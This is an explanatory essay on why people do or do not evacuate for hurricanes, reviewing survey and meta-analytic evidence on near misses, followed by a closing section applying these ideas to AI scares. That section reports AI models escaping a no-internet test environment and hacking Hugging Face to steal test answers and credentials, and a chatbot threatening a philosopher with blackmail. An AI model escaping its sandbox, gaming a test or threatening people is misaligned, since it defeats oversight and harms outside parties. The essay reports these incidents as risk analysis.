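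Trouble getting home can also put people off evacuating. After Matthew, officials took days to let evacuees back onto Hilton Head Island. Neighbours who had stayed posted pictures of houses with little or no damage, and the evacuees were furious. They could see in hindsight that they hadn't needed to leave, and they still couldn't go home. In the 2011 study, 74 percent of people said they would evacuate if they couldn't return for three days, but only 55 percent would if it were a week and 45 percent if it were two. Officials on the island said they had learned from Matthew to bring people back sooner and to tell them more clearly when they could return.

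## Across many storms, does past experience predict who leaves?

The South Carolina studies covered only a few storms in one state. In 1991, Baker, who later ran the government survey after Bertha and Fran, reviewed surveys from at least 12 hurricanes. The people most likely to leave lived in exposed places or mobile homes, had received official notices, or thought they were personally in danger. Past experience predicted little, and its effect varied from study to study. Baker also found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would leave again.

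A survey of a few hundred people can easily miss a modest effect, so a series of inconclusive results could mean either that experience doesn't matter or that each survey was too small. Later researchers tried to settle the question by combining the results.

### Pooling the surveys

*Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (Huang, 2014) reports what was apparently the first meta-analysis in disaster research. A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. This one covered 35 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of imaginary or approaching ones, published between 1991 and 2013.

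The common scale was the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive r for experience means that people with experience were more likely to leave, and a negative r means that they were less likely to. Larger studies count for more in the average:

average r = Σ(n × r) / Σn

where n is the number of people in each study. For example, if a study of 200 people finds r = .10 and a study of 800 finds r = −.05, the average is (20 − 40) / 1,000 = −.02.

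Correlations are easier to picture as percentages. If half of a town has been through a hurricane and half of the town evacuates, r is the evacuation rate of the experienced group minus that of the other group. An r of .02 would mean that 51 percent of experienced people left, compared with 49 percent of the others. The last column of the table shows Huang's results for real hurricanes in this form.

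| | Studies | Average r | 95% interval | Equivalent evacuation rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 16 | .36 | .31 to .42 | 68% with, 32% without |
| Seeing neighbours or other peers leave | 8 | .32 | .24 to .40 | 66% with, 34% without |
| Living in a risk area | 18 | .17 | .09 to .24 | 58.5% with, 41.5% without |
| Past hurricane experience | 17 | .02 | −.06 to .09 | 51% with, 49% without |
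| Earlier unnecessary evacuation | 5 | −.06 | −.15 to .04 | 47% with, 53% without |

On average, then, hurricane experience barely predicted whether people would leave. Official warnings were a much better predictor, although the correlation of .36 may be too high because some studies reported regression results, which Huang had to convert to correlations. The average across the seven studies that reported plain correlations was only .25.

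Four of the five studies of unnecessary evacuations found that people who had once left unnecessarily were significantly less likely to leave again, and the fifth found no significant relationship. Huang required at least six studies before drawing conclusions about a factor, so there was one too few to draw a conclusion here.

Huang calculated the interval from the sampling error of a single average-sized study, about 411 people, although the five studies included 2,055 people in total. If all five were measuring the same effect, the usual calculation would give an interval of about −.10 to −.02, which excludes zero. But their results ranged from −.16 to .15, more than chance alone would easily explain, so the effect probably varied between storms. Allowing for that variation widens the interval to about −.16 to .04. The studies therefore suggest a small drop in evacuation after an unnecessary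 trip, but they are also consistent with no drop, or with one of about 15 percentage points.

Huang's five studies may also have made different comparisons. Baker's South Carolina figures for Bertha and Fran give a correlation of about .57, far above the highest of the five, because people who had left unnecessarily for Bertha were much more likely to leave for Fran than people who had stayed. Some of the five may have tested whether an unnecessary evacuation affected people's decisions, or adjusted for other differences between households. An unnecessary evacuation could make people less willing to leave than they were before, even if they remained much more willing than neighbours who never go.

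### Later reviews

*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) is a meta-analysis that included 38 studies of real storms, three more than the dissertation. Official warnings, mobile homes, risk areas and the expectation of severe personal harm all had consistent effects. The results for experience were still weak. About two-thirds of the studies found no significant relationship between experience and evacuation, according to *The Effects of Past Hurricane Experiences on Evacuation Intentions through Risk Perception* (Demuth, Morss and colleagues, 2016). In the dissertation, the share was 12 out of 17.

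*Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane* (Mensour, 2024) is a summary of the 2016 article for Evidence Aid, which publishes summaries of disaster research. Mensour wrote that an earlier unnecessary evacuation did not influence later decisions, and that the findings allay concerns about false alarms. This is too strong if the article's figures resemble those in the dissertation, because an average that is not significantly different from zero does not rule out an effect, especially when it is based on so few studies.

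A separate meta-analysis by Karaye and colleagues, *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), pooled 36 studies published between 1999 and 2018. They found that people were more likely to evacuate if they lived in mobile homes, saw the risk as high, or were female or Hispanic. They did not link past experience to evacuation. This agrees with Huang's result but only partly confirms it, because the two reviews cover many of the same years and probably many of the same surveys.

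*Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017) reviewed 83 papers on hurricanes, floods, tsunamis, fires and volcanoes without pooling their results. It cites five papers in which people with disaster experience were less likely to evacuate, six in which they were more likely to, and three that found no relationship. This count ignores the size of each study and effect, but it shows that studies often find an effect of experience and differ mainly on its direction.

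### How an average near zero can hide real effects

Huang's 17 results for past experience ranged from −.12 to .30. Huang's statistic for the differences between them was 133. It would have been about 16 if every study had measured the same effect, so chance cannot explain most of the variation.

Huang estimated that, after removing variation due to chance, the true correlation would fall between −.11 and .14 for about four out of five storms (an 80 percent credibility interval). Experienced residents would therefore range from about 11 percentage points less likely to leave than others to about 14 points more likely.

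Opposite effects can also cancel out within one town. Suppose 500 newcomers and 500 people with hurricane experience face the same storm, and half of the newcomers leave. Of the experienced people, 300 came through an earlier storm unharmed, and 40 percent of them (120) leave. The other 200 suffered damage, and 65 percent of them (130) leave. In total, half of the experienced people leave too. A researcher who asked only about experience would report a correlation of zero, although the harmless storm lowered evacuation by 10 percentage points in one group and the damaging storm raised it by 15 in the other.

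Years of living on the coast seem to have mixed effects too. Thompson and colleagues report that long-time residents were generally less likely to evacuate and saw less risk, which would fit the near-miss effect if they had sat through many weak storms. But they were also better at finding their risk zone on a map, and people who can do this are more likely to leave.

### What surveys count as experience

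Demuth and colleagues think the broad questions in many surveys are part of the problem. Someone who fled New Orleans and lost a house there might say yes when asked whether they had experienced Katrina, but so might someone who lived far away and watched the news from the flooded city for days.

Other surveys add up the answers to several questions. If a survey gives one point for having evacuated and one for property damage, someone who left and came home to an undamaged house gets the same score as someone who stayed and lost the roof, even though the two may have drawn opposite lessons. Lazo, Bostrom and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Hurricane Evacuation Intentions*, note that researchers have measured experience in many ways, which may be why the findings are so mixed.

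Asking people directly whether experience influenced them does not solve the problem. Huang reports that 83 percent of households in a 2010 study by Brommer and Senkbeil said they relied on past experience, far more than in Dow and Cutter's surveys. Huang left such answers out of the meta-analysis, partly because people often have a poor understanding of why they act as they do.

In their own survey, Demuth and colleagues asked about six kinds of experience separately. They analysed answers from 255 people in and around Miami-Dade County's two highest-risk evacuation zones. About 46 percent came from households where someone had evacuated for a hurricane, and 56 percent from households with property damage. About 27 percent reported other financial losses, such as lost income, and 44 percent reported emotional distress. Only five people reported an injury or death in the household, too few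 to analyse. The sixth question asked respondents to rate how severe the effects of all their hurricanes had been, from 1 to 7.

Of the people who had never evacuated, suffered damage or lost money because of a storm, 13 percent still reported emotional distress from one. A survey that measured harm only by damage would count them as unharmed, although their distress might make them quicker to leave the next time.

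However, the survey could not isolate a near miss. On the severity question, 26 people said they had no experience or didn't know, and the researchers combined them with people who had been through a hurricane and found it "not at all severe". By my count of the percentages they give,

 the lowest category held about 55 people, so roughly 29 of them had been through a hurricane that affected them little. The near-miss effect concerns exactly these 29 people, and the analysis treated them the same as people with no experience at all.

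### Effects that work against each other

Demuth and colleagues then asked everyone to imagine a Category 4 storm, Hurricane Julia, that might reach Miami within 48 hours. People rated how likely they were to evacuate from 0 to 10, and the average was 7.0. They also answered questions about how likely and damaging they thought the storm would be, how afraid they felt, whether they thought they could manage to evacuate, and whether they thought evacuating would keep them safe. People who scored higher on any of these four measures said they were more likely to evacuate.

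Emotional distress in past hurricanes had almost exactly zero effect on intentions overall. But the researchers found two opposing effects behind that zero. People with past distress scored 1.49 points higher on the fear scale, and each point of fear went with a rise of 0.07 in evacuation intention. They also scored 0.73 points lower on the scale for being able to evacuate, and each point on that scale was worth 0.13. The two effects were therefore

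1.49 × 0.07 ≈ +0.10

−0.73 × 0.13 ≈ −0.10

A frightening storm seemed to make people more eager to get out and less sure that they could.

Unexpectedly, people who had suffered property damage were less likely to think that evacuating would keep them safe, which lowered their intention to leave by about 0.19 points. Demuth and colleagues suggest that these people may want to stay and protect their property, or may see hurricanes as more of a threat to houses than to lives. By contrast, Thompson and colleagues cite a study in which people who had suffered property damage in a wildfire were more willing to evacuate for the next fire.

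The evidence for the discouraging effects is fairly weak. Demuth and colleagues counted an effect as significant if its 90 percent interval excluded zero. They tested 20 indirect effects, so about two could have passed by chance. The effect of distress through people's doubts about being able to leave and the effect of property damage would both have failed the stricter 95 percent test. The sample was also unusual, because the researchers mailed invitations to 17,050 addresses and received only 260 completed surveys. All of these effects were small on a ten-point scale. The study shows well how opposite effects can cancel out, but it doesn't reliably show how large they are among coastal residents in general.

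Other studies have also found that experience changes how people see a new storm, but not always in the same direction. Demuth and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang's group in which experience made people expect more personal harm from a real hurricane, and so made them more likely to leave. But in the Stormview simulation, Floridians with hurricane experience worried less. The direction may depend on what happened to people in the earlier storm, but neither study fully separates the effects of different past experiences.

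### People who stayed before

The clearest result in the Miami survey was that people from households that had evacuated before rated their likelihood of leaving 1.59 points higher than others did. Thompson and colleagues also describe earlier evacuation as a robust predictor. In a study by Murray-Tuite and colleagues, 70 percent of people made the same choice for Hurricane Ivan in 2004 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and those who left for Ivan were nearly six times as likely to leave for Katrina.

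These figures seem to show that leaving teaches people to leave and staying teaches them to stay. But the same pattern can appear when nobody learns anything. Suppose half of a town's households have an 80 percent chance of leaving for any hurricane, the other half have a 20 percent chance, and no storm ever changes their minds. Of the households that leave for the first storm, 80 percent are the kind that usually leave. The share that leaves for the second storm is then

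0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent

Only 32 percent of households that stayed the first time left the second time. The first choice predicts the second well, with 68 percent of households making the same choice both times, close to the 70 percent for Ivan and Katrina.

People's own choices partly determine which experience they have, which is called a selection problem. Demuth and colleagues recognise that some people may have evacuated before, and plan to do so again, because they dislike risk or tend to leave for every hurricane. About 60 percent of the link between past evacuation and intention did not run through any of the four beliefs they measured. That would fit a lasting tendency to leave, but it would also fit practical knowledge, since people who have evacuated once know what to pack and where to go.

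Housing can similarly make near misses seem to cause people to stay. Lazo and colleagues surveyed 804 people in the Miami and Houston areas and found that those who thought their homes were vulnerable to wind were more likely to say they would evacuate. A family in a strong concrete house may therefore stay for every storm and come through unharmed each time. A researcher might conclude that the harmless storms made the family complacent, when the house explains both the lack of damage and the decision to stay. A family that cannot afford a hotel may also stay every time, without ever feeling safe.

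Selection can hide a near-miss effect as well as imitate one. People near the shore probably go through more hurricanes than people inland, and they also receive more evacuation orders. Suppose the correlation between experience and receiving an order is .20. If Huang's correlation of .36 between orders and evacuation reflects the effect of the orders, they would add about .20 × .36, or .07, to the correlation between experience and leaving. A true effect of −.05 would then appear in the survey as .02, the same as Huang's average for experience.

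Researchers can adjust for differences such as income and type of house only if they have measured them. Following the same households from storm to storm works better, but few researchers have done it. Thompson and colleagues found only four studies that questioned people more than once, and only two of those began before the disaster. Keeping everyone in such a study is also hard. For *Hurricane Threat and Evacuation Intentions*, researchers telephoned members of an existing panel during a hurricane warning and again after the threat had passed. They reached 95 people both times but missed another 54, who were younger on average.

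Households do not choose where a storm turns, so comparing South Carolina, which Bertha missed, with North Carolina, which it struck, is less prone to selection bias than comparing people who stayed with people who left.

### Why experiments and surveys disagree

In experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, people who read about a harmless near miss were less willing to evacuate. Selection cannot explain this, because the researchers decided what each person read. Yet across 17 surveys of real storms, past experience made almost no difference, on average, to whether people left.

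One possible explanation is that hypothetical storms exaggerate the effect, because a real storm gives people much more to consider. Huang's results partly fit this. Official warnings had an average correlation with leaving of .36 in real storms but only .15 in hypothetical ones. For the storm's intensity, the correlation was .07 in real storms and .31 in hypothetical ones. The difference for intensity may be partly an artefact, because researchers can describe a weak storm to some people and a very strong one to others, whereas everyone in a survey of a single real hurricane faced the same storm.

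Surveys about imaginary storms also find little effect of general experience, so the use of imaginary storms cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues found two such surveys, with an average correlation of −.06 and an interval of −.17 to .04, which overlaps heavily with the result for real storms. They also found that studies of real and imaginary storms gave similar results for 10 of the 17 factors they compared.

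More importantly, the two kinds of study compare different groups. The experiments compare people who know of a harmless near miss with people who know of none, while most surveys compare people who have had any hurricane experience, harmless or not, with people who have had none. The results for unnecessary evacuations do not fill this gap, because they concern people who left, and the near-miss effect is most worrying among people who stayed and were unharmed.

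A fairly large near-miss effect could easily disappear in such a mixture. Suppose a harmless storm makes people 15 percentage points less likely to leave, but only 30 percent of experienced residents have had that kind of storm, and the others are unaffected. The evacuation rate among all experienced residents would fall by only 4.5 points. If half of the town had experience and about half of the town left, the correlation would be about −.045, which is inside Huang's interval of −.06 to .09.

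The effect may also be weaker in people who remember real storms, which could be why reading about earlier storms made no detectable difference to the Floridians in the Stormview simulation.

Experience may matter mainly through what people believe about the next storm. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* surveyed people about an imaginary hurricane and found that the strongest predictors of their evacuation intentions were the beliefs that evacuating would reduce personal harm and that staying home could get people hurt. A harmless storm could weaken the second belief in one household but not another, depending on whether the family thinks the house protected them or the storm happened to turn. Given the surveys, hurricane experience in general probably doesn't keep large numbers of people at home, but it could still have a substantial effect on those who stayed and came through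 unharmed.

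## How did residents respond after Irene, Irma, Dorian and Helene?

If a harmless storm keeps people at home for the next one, the effect should be easiest to find where a deadly storm came soon after a mild one. This happened in New York City with Irene (2011) and Sandy (2012), and in southwest Florida with Irma (2017) and Ian (2022). Researchers also questioned Floridians while Hurricane Dorian threatened them in 2019, and again after it turned away. Pinellas County, on Tampa Bay, is a contrast because Hurricane Helene flooded parts of it in 2024, thirteen days before Hurricane Milton came ashore.

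### Irene and Sandy in New York

Before both Irene and Sandy, Mayor Michael Bloomberg ordered everyone in Zone A, New York City's most exposed coastal areas, to leave. About 375,000 people lived there by the time of Sandy. The city escaped the worst of Irene, but Sandy's surge went well beyond Zone A, and 43 New Yorkers died.

The city then polled 509 Zone A residents, according to WNYC's *City* (2013). Gibbs and Holloway (2013) reported in *Hurricane Sandy After Action Report and Recommendations to Mayor Michael R. Bloomberg* that 63 percent had stayed home and 33 percent had left as Sandy approached. Thirty-two percent said Irene had made them less likely to leave for Sandy, 19 percent said it had made them more likely, and 43 percent said it had made no difference.

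The margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 6 points in a poll of this size, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This is fairly direct evidence that a mild storm discouraged more people from evacuating than it encouraged. But it doesn't show how many people changed their decision. Someone whom Irene made "somewhat less likely" to leave may have left anyway, or may never have intended to go. People also answered after a deadly flood, when those who had stayed may have wanted to explain their choice.

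When pollsters asked people who had stayed for Sandy to give their own reasons, only 2 percent said they had left unnecessarily in past storms. Most of those who stayed could not have given that reason, because they had stayed for Irene too. The most common reason, given by 22 percent, was that Sandy wasn't strong enough to be dangerous even if it hit. As in South Carolina, these answers are stronger evidence against the cry-wolf effect than against the near-miss effect.

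Surveys disagree about evacuation rates. *Evacuation in New York City During Hurricanes Irene and Sandy*, a New York City health department brief, found that 31 percent of Zone A residents evacuated for Irene and 37 percent for Sandy. These figures include people who left during or after the storm. Only 53 percent of those who evacuated for Sandy, or about 20 percent of the zone, left before it arrived. *Hurricane Sandy Evacuation Among World Trade Center Health Registry Enrollees* (Brown, Gargano and colleagues, 2016) reports another survey, which covered 1,162 Zone A residents whom the city was already following because of their exposure to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

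| Survey | Left for Irene | Left before Sandy | Left for Sandy at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and Holloway | not reported | 33% | not reported |
| City of New York | 31% | about 20% | 37% |
| Brown and colleagues | about 38% | 24% | 51% |

The health department had no information on when people left for Irene. Nearly all of them plausibly left before the storm, because Irene did little damage that would have driven them out later. If so, early evacuation fell from about 30 percent for Irene to 20 percent for Sandy. But if the city's poll is right that 33 percent left as Sandy approached, early evacuation did not fall.

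Half of Zone A residents knew during Irene that they lived in an evacuation zone, compared with 88 percent in the poll after Sandy. People who knew were much more likely to leave, so greater awareness should have raised evacuation for Sandy and could have hidden some reluctance to leave caused by Irene.

The official order seems to have had only a modest effect. Gibbs and Holloway wrote that 78 percent of people who knew they lived in a vulnerable area and heard an official instruction to leave did so, compared with 68 percent of those who heard none. Those rates can't be right if only a third of people in the zone left. The figures probably meant that 78 percent of those who left and 68 percent of those who stayed had heard an instruction, which would make the overall share 71 percent, as the poll found. On that reading, about 38 percent of people who heard the instruction left, compared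 with about 26 percent of those who did not. That difference is much smaller than in most of the hurricanes that Huang reviewed. A cry-wolf effect could explain it, but so could many people's belief that the storm was weak.

Brown and colleagues found that people who had evacuated for Irene had about 2.4 times the odds of evacuating for Sandy as those who had stayed, after adjusting for other differences. Judging from their figures, about 69 percent of those who evacuated for Irene did so again for Sandy, compared with 40 percent of those who stayed for Irene. As with Ivan and Katrina, a lasting tendency to leave or stay could produce this pattern even if Irene made everyone slightly less likely to evacuate for Sandy. The repeat rate is well below the 89 percent that Baker found in South Carolina after Bertha, although the samples and storms were very different.

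The Dresch family of Staten Island evacuated for Irene and returned to find that burglars had broken in, according to a New York World story that MintPress News reprinted. They stayed for Sandy, and the father and his 13-year-old daughter died. The burglary raised C, the burden of leaving, which gave them a reason to stay even if they took the forecast seriously.

The same story included some evidence against a false-alarm effect. Robert Meyer, who designed the simulated hurricane game, had helped survey residents before both storms and found no difference in routine preparations such as buying food and water. His team had not yet analysed its evacuation data. Fewer people used the city's shelters for Sandy (6,100, down from 9,600), but only a tiny share of the zone's residents went to shelters either time.

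Baker told the paper about Panama City Beach, Florida, where officials ordered two evacuations for Hurricane Elena in 1985 and a third for Hurricane Kate later that year. Almost the same percentage of people left each time, even though Elena never hit the town. However, people there had seen many hurricane warnings. Irene had brought New York its first major one in more than two decades, so a single harmless storm gave New Yorkers more reason to change their minds.

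### Irma and Ian in southwest Florida

When Ian came ashore at Cayo Costa in September 2022, some Lee County residents had good reason to remember Irma as a storm whose worst surge never came. Ian killed 149 people across Florida by the state's count, an estimated 60 percent of them by drowning. Many people in Fort Myers and Fort Myers Beach had stayed because they thought Ian would miss them, according to the Miami Herald's *Florida’s hurricane-weary Gulf Coast residents evacuated for Milton. How lives were saved* (2024).

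Irma may have taught Fort Myers residents to expect a late turn, but the forecast for Ian gave them a more immediate reason to think the storm would miss them. *Influence of COVID-19 Conditions on Resident Evacuation Behavior During Hurricane Ian* (Paxton, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both 48 and 24 hours before landfall, the forecast cone was centred on St. Petersburg, with Cayo Costa at its southern edge. Someone in Fort Myers who concentrated on the middle of the cone would have expected the storm to pass well to the north, even without remembering Irma. That would be a misjudgement of the chance of harm, not the near-miss effect as Dillon describes it.

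Lee County officials also acted late, issuing mandatory orders only about 32 hours before Ian's landfall. Stopa and Schumacher (2025), in *Awareness and Action*, compared panel survey answers with a database of Florida's evacuation orders for the storm and found that 44 percent of respondents under an order did not know it.

The survey by Paxton and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much evacuation orders might matter. Of the 2,195 Florida respondents, 56 percent stayed home. Among those who said they were under a mandatory order, 70 percent left, compared with about 20 percent of those who said they were not. Part of this 50-point gap exists because officials order people out of the most dangerous places, where more would leave anyway. But if an order raised evacuation by only 25 points, delaying it could easily keep more people at home than a near-miss effect of a size consistent with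 earlier surveys.

Only 7.7 percent of those who stayed said they had wanted to leave but waited until it was too late. But the sample covered people in Ian's path across Florida, including many in the Tampa Bay area, and the share may have been higher in Lee County. The researchers recruited through email, social media and local contacts, so the respondents were unusually well educated and well off.

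Traffic influenced the decisions of 41 percent of those who stayed for Ian. In explaining why people stayed, a resident of Collier County, just south of Lee, remembered the drive up Interstate 75 during Irma as a nightmare that "crawled to Georgia". This reason is closer to evacuation fatigue than to the near-miss effect.

The survey was mainly about COVID-19 and was not designed to measure Irma's influence. To measure it, researchers would need to compare residents of the same evacuation zone who stayed through Irma unharmed with those who evacuated and those who moved there later. Without that comparison, the late orders and the misread cone are better-supported explanations for what happened in Lee County than complacency after Irma.

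### Worry during and after Dorian

For *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) interviewed 871 Floridians by telephone between August 29 and September 2, 2019, before anyone knew how the storm would turn out. All lived in flood-prone areas where forecasters expected Dorian to strike. The storm reached Category 5 during the interview period but never made landfall in Florida. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered a second survey.

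Both surveys asked how worried people were about flooding at their home, whether they thought the danger was high enough to be concerned about, how likely a flood was each year, and how much repairs would cost. Average worry fell from 2.6 to 2.4, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.017). The other three averages also fell, but those changes could easily have been due to chance.

With 255 people, that p-value implies that worry fell by between about 0.04 and 0.36 points. The researchers tested four measures. If the measures were independent and nothing had really changed, at least one would show a result this strong about 7 percent of the time. However, the researchers had predicted a fall, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely.

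The more serious problem is that the first interview took place during an emergency, and the researchers had no measurement of worry from before the threat. Suppose average worry was 2.6 during Dorian and had fallen to 2.4 by winter. If it was 2.3 in an ordinary month before the storm, people were still slightly more worried than usual that winter. The miss would have made them complacent only if their ordinary level had been higher than 2.4, for example 2.5.

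Alarm probably accounts for at least part of the fall. Worry and concern were higher on the second and third days of the interviews than at the beginning, and risk perception also rose during storms in the repeated Gulf Coast survey. Worry would fall back after such a peak even if people had learned nothing from the miss.

The results fit only part of Dillon's theory. Worry fell while the estimated probability of a flood stayed about the same, as expected if near misses change how risky a flood feels rather than how likely people think it is. But if Dorian had made flooding seem milder, people should also have expected repairs to cost less, and that estimate did not fall significantly. The question covered damage to the house and its contents, so people may have become less afraid for their own safety without expecting less damage to their property.

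People's general attitude to risk changed more. Average risk aversion fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. De Wolf and colleagues think people became more cautious during the emergency and then relaxed. The survey method might also explain some of the change, since everyone answered the first survey by telephone but some answered the second online. Dillon and Tinsley saw no such change in their 2015 experiment, but their participants had not spent several days waiting for a Category 5 hurricane.

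Surprisingly, people whose homes had flooded before were more likely than others to become less worried and concerned after Dorian. They may have found the escape especially reassuring. But they were also more worried during the threat, so their worry had more room to decrease.

About one in four people in the first survey did not know that they lived in an area Dorian could affect, so they are unlikely to have felt that they had a lucky escape. The sample was also much older and better educated than coastal Florida as a whole. About half were 65 or over, compared with a quarter of the population.

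The panel avoids the selection problem because it compares each person with themselves, but it covers only one storm. De Wolf and colleagues did not measure whether people who became less worried were less likely to evacuate the next time. A fall of 0.2 points in general worry about flooding might not affect whether people leave once officials issue an order.

### Helene and Milton in Pinellas County

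On September 26, 2024, Helene's centre passed offshore of Pinellas County before making landfall much farther north. Its surge still flooded the barrier islands and other low-lying areas, and twelve people died in the county. On October 9, Milton made landfall to the south, near Siesta Key.

In the preliminary report *Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making in Pinellas County* (Dunn, Ibarcena Woll and colleagues, 2026), 842 of 1,247 residents (67.5 percent) said they stayed home for Helene, but only 373 of 1,295 (28.8 percent) said they stayed home for Milton. The share who left more than doubled in under two weeks.

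Wider evacuation orders explain part of the 39-point increase in evacuation, but probably only a minority of it. Officials ordered Zone A and mobile home residents to leave for Helene, and added Zones B and C for Milton. The share of respondents who said they were under a mandatory order rose from 45 to 53 percent. If an order raises evacuation by 50 points, as the raw gap in the Ian survey would suggest, that 8-point rise would add about 4 points to the evacuation rate. Judging by the zones respondents lived in, the orders reached about another 18 percent of the sample, which would add about 9 points.

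The forecast was also much more frightening for Milton than for Helene. Milton reached Category 5 over the Gulf and seemed to be heading straight for Tampa Bay. Tampa's mayor told people in the evacuation areas that if they stayed, "you are going to die". The share of respondents who expected the storm to be very or extremely serious for their community rose from 34 percent before Helene to 79 percent before Milton. Many recalled warnings of 10 to 15 feet of surge as the main reason they left.

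But some respondents said they took the warnings about Milton more seriously because Helene's surge had been worse than they expected. One said that Helene had flooded their car and they were not going to take that chance again. Flooding, power loss or damage forced only 11.5 percent of respondents to leave the place where they had sheltered from Helene. Many of the others came through safely but could see flood damage nearby. For them Helene was a vulnerable near miss, and their increased caution is consistent with the experiments.

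The survey cannot separate Helene's effect on the increase from that of Milton's forecast, because all the respondents had been through Helene and heard the forecast. It would help to compare households that Helene flooded with households in the same evacuation zone that stayed dry. They all heard the same forecast, so a difference between them would more plausibly come from their experience of Helene in September.

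The share of residents who were very or extremely confident that they could evacuate safely also fell, from 62 percent before Helene to 40 percent before Milton. Even so, many more evacuated for Milton. In the Miami survey by Demuth and colleagues, fear and such doubts cancelled each other out, but in Pinellas fear or the official warnings evidently outweighed the doubts.

Dunn and colleagues also state that only 15.1 percent of those who stayed for Helene stayed for Milton too, and that the rest evacuated. This cannot easily be true of the whole sample. Of the 842 people who stayed for Helene, 15.1 percent is about 127. But 373 people stayed for Milton, so the other 246 or so would have to have left for Helene or not answered the question about it. Only 405 respondents left for Helene, so more than half of them would have had to stay for Milton, which looked far more dangerous.

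The 85 percent figure appears in a part of the report about people who stayed despite mandatory orders, so it probably applies only to them. In the whole sample, the totals imply that at least about 57 percent of those who stayed for Helene left for Milton. That minimum assumes that everyone who stayed for Milton had also stayed for Helene. If 89 percent of those who left for Helene left again, as after Bertha in South Carolina, the share who switched from staying to leaving would be about 63 percent, which is still a very large change but well below 85 percent.

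The respondents were volunteers, and emergency managers helped distribute the survey. About three-quarters were women, and 92 percent were non-Hispanic White, compared with 71 percent of the county. They were recalling decisions made at least six months earlier. People interested in hurricane safety may be more likely both to answer such a survey and to have evacuated for Hurricane Milton, so the true evacuation rate could have been lower. The increase from one storm to the next is harder to dismiss, because mostly the same people reported both decisions.

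Most people who stayed in mandatory evacuation zones trusted local authorities to guide their decision, about 60 percent for Helene and 68 percent for Milton. Distrust came up less often as a reason for staying than a home that was elevated or had never flooded, a pet that no affordable hotel would take, or traffic on the few roads off the barrier islands.

### What phones recorded

Researchers at Columbia University used phone-location data, which doesn't rely on people's memory, to compare movements before Helene and Milton in the regions each storm affected. Travel out of the region rose by 29 percent before Milton but only 5 percent before Helene, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits*.

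This matches the direction of the Pinellas survey, but it is not evidence that experiencing Helene made people more likely to evacuate. The two percentages describe largely different people, because Helene mainly affected inland areas as far away as Virginia, while Milton mainly affected parts of Florida where hurricanes are common. Within Helene's path, movement increased more in coastal counties than inland, which suggests that location explains much of the gap.

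The measure would also miss many evacuations, because a family that drives ten miles from a barrier island to a friend's house on higher ground may never leave the region. Phone data would be more useful for this question if researchers followed phones from the same neighbourhoods through both storms and compared streets that Helene had flooded with similar streets it had not.

### After Milton missed Tampa

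Milton was a near miss for Tampa itself. The storm made landfall to the south, about 25 miles from a track that would have pushed a large surge up the bay, and its winds drew water out of the bay instead. Brian Haus, an ocean scientist at the University of Miami, told the Miami Herald that the worst case would have been a landfall just north of the bay. Residents who had left after hearing that they would die returned to find that the surge had not arrived.

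The Pinellas survey, which ran from April to August 2025, suggests that not many evacuees came to see leaving for Milton as a waste. About 57 percent strongly agreed that they had made the right choice for Milton, almost exactly the same share as for Helene. Far more people left for Milton, and the feared surge did not come, so the figure should have been lower if many of them had regretted leaving.

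Only 56 percent of respondents said they were somewhat or extremely likely to leave for a future major hurricane, although 71 percent had left for Milton. This may be an early sign that the miss made people less willing to leave, but the question did not describe a storm heading for Tampa Bay or an evacuation order, and about a quarter of respondents lived outside every evacuation zone. Without answers to the same question from before Milton, we can't tell whether their willingness had fallen.

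*2025 Annual Hurricane Preparedness and Mitigation Poll Report* (Ilcheva and Lerma, 2025) compares answers to the same questions in statewide polls before and after the 2024 hurricane season. The June 2025 survey included 803 Floridians, mostly homeowners. The share who said they would not leave under any circumstances rose from 11.1 percent in 2024 to 13.1 percent in 2025, while the share who felt somewhat or extremely vulnerable to hurricane damage or flooding rose from 46.6 to 51.7 percent.

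The increase in refusals is too small to mean much. If the 2024 poll was about the same size, chance alone could shift the difference by about 3 points in either direction. The wording of the question also affected the answers more than the year did. When the 2025 poll asked when people would evacuate, 21.7 percent said "probably never", but when it asked where they would go, only 13.1 percent said they would not leave. Ilcheva and Lerma suggest that some people may not think of staying with relatives as evacuating.

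The rise in people's sense of vulnerability is closer to being statistically significant, whereas a reassuring near miss would have lowered it. But only a fifth of the sample lived in the three Tampa Bay counties. The rest included people in places that neither storm threatened and people elsewhere in Florida whom Helene or Milton had harmed. Even in Tampa Bay, many residents had seen Helene's flooding two weeks before Milton missed, so a greater sense of danger there might be due more to Helene than to the near miss.

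## Would the causes of complacency about storms also operate with AI?

The hurricane studies suggest which conditions make a harmless event reassuring, though they don't directly show how people react to AI scares. Only some of those conditions hold for AI. A good test case is a July 2026 incident in which two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that was meant to have no internet access. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached some internal data and login credentials, but the damage was limited.

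### A hazard that grows between scares

A coastal house faces roughly the same range of hurricanes from one decade to the next. Seas rise and buildings age, but slowly, and a family can compare the category of the approaching storm with that of the last one. AI systems, however, can become much more capable between one scare and the next. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages telling the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. According to a March 2026 commentary in Fortune, most people weren't too worried because they knew it couldn't. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions, now can. Because the 2023 chatbot could only write text, the harmless outcome was poor evidence about an agent, much as coming through a Category 1 hurricane is poor evidence about a Category 4.

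A short calculation shows how much this matters. If pᵢ is the chance that scare number i ends in disaster, the chance of coming through n scares unharmed is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

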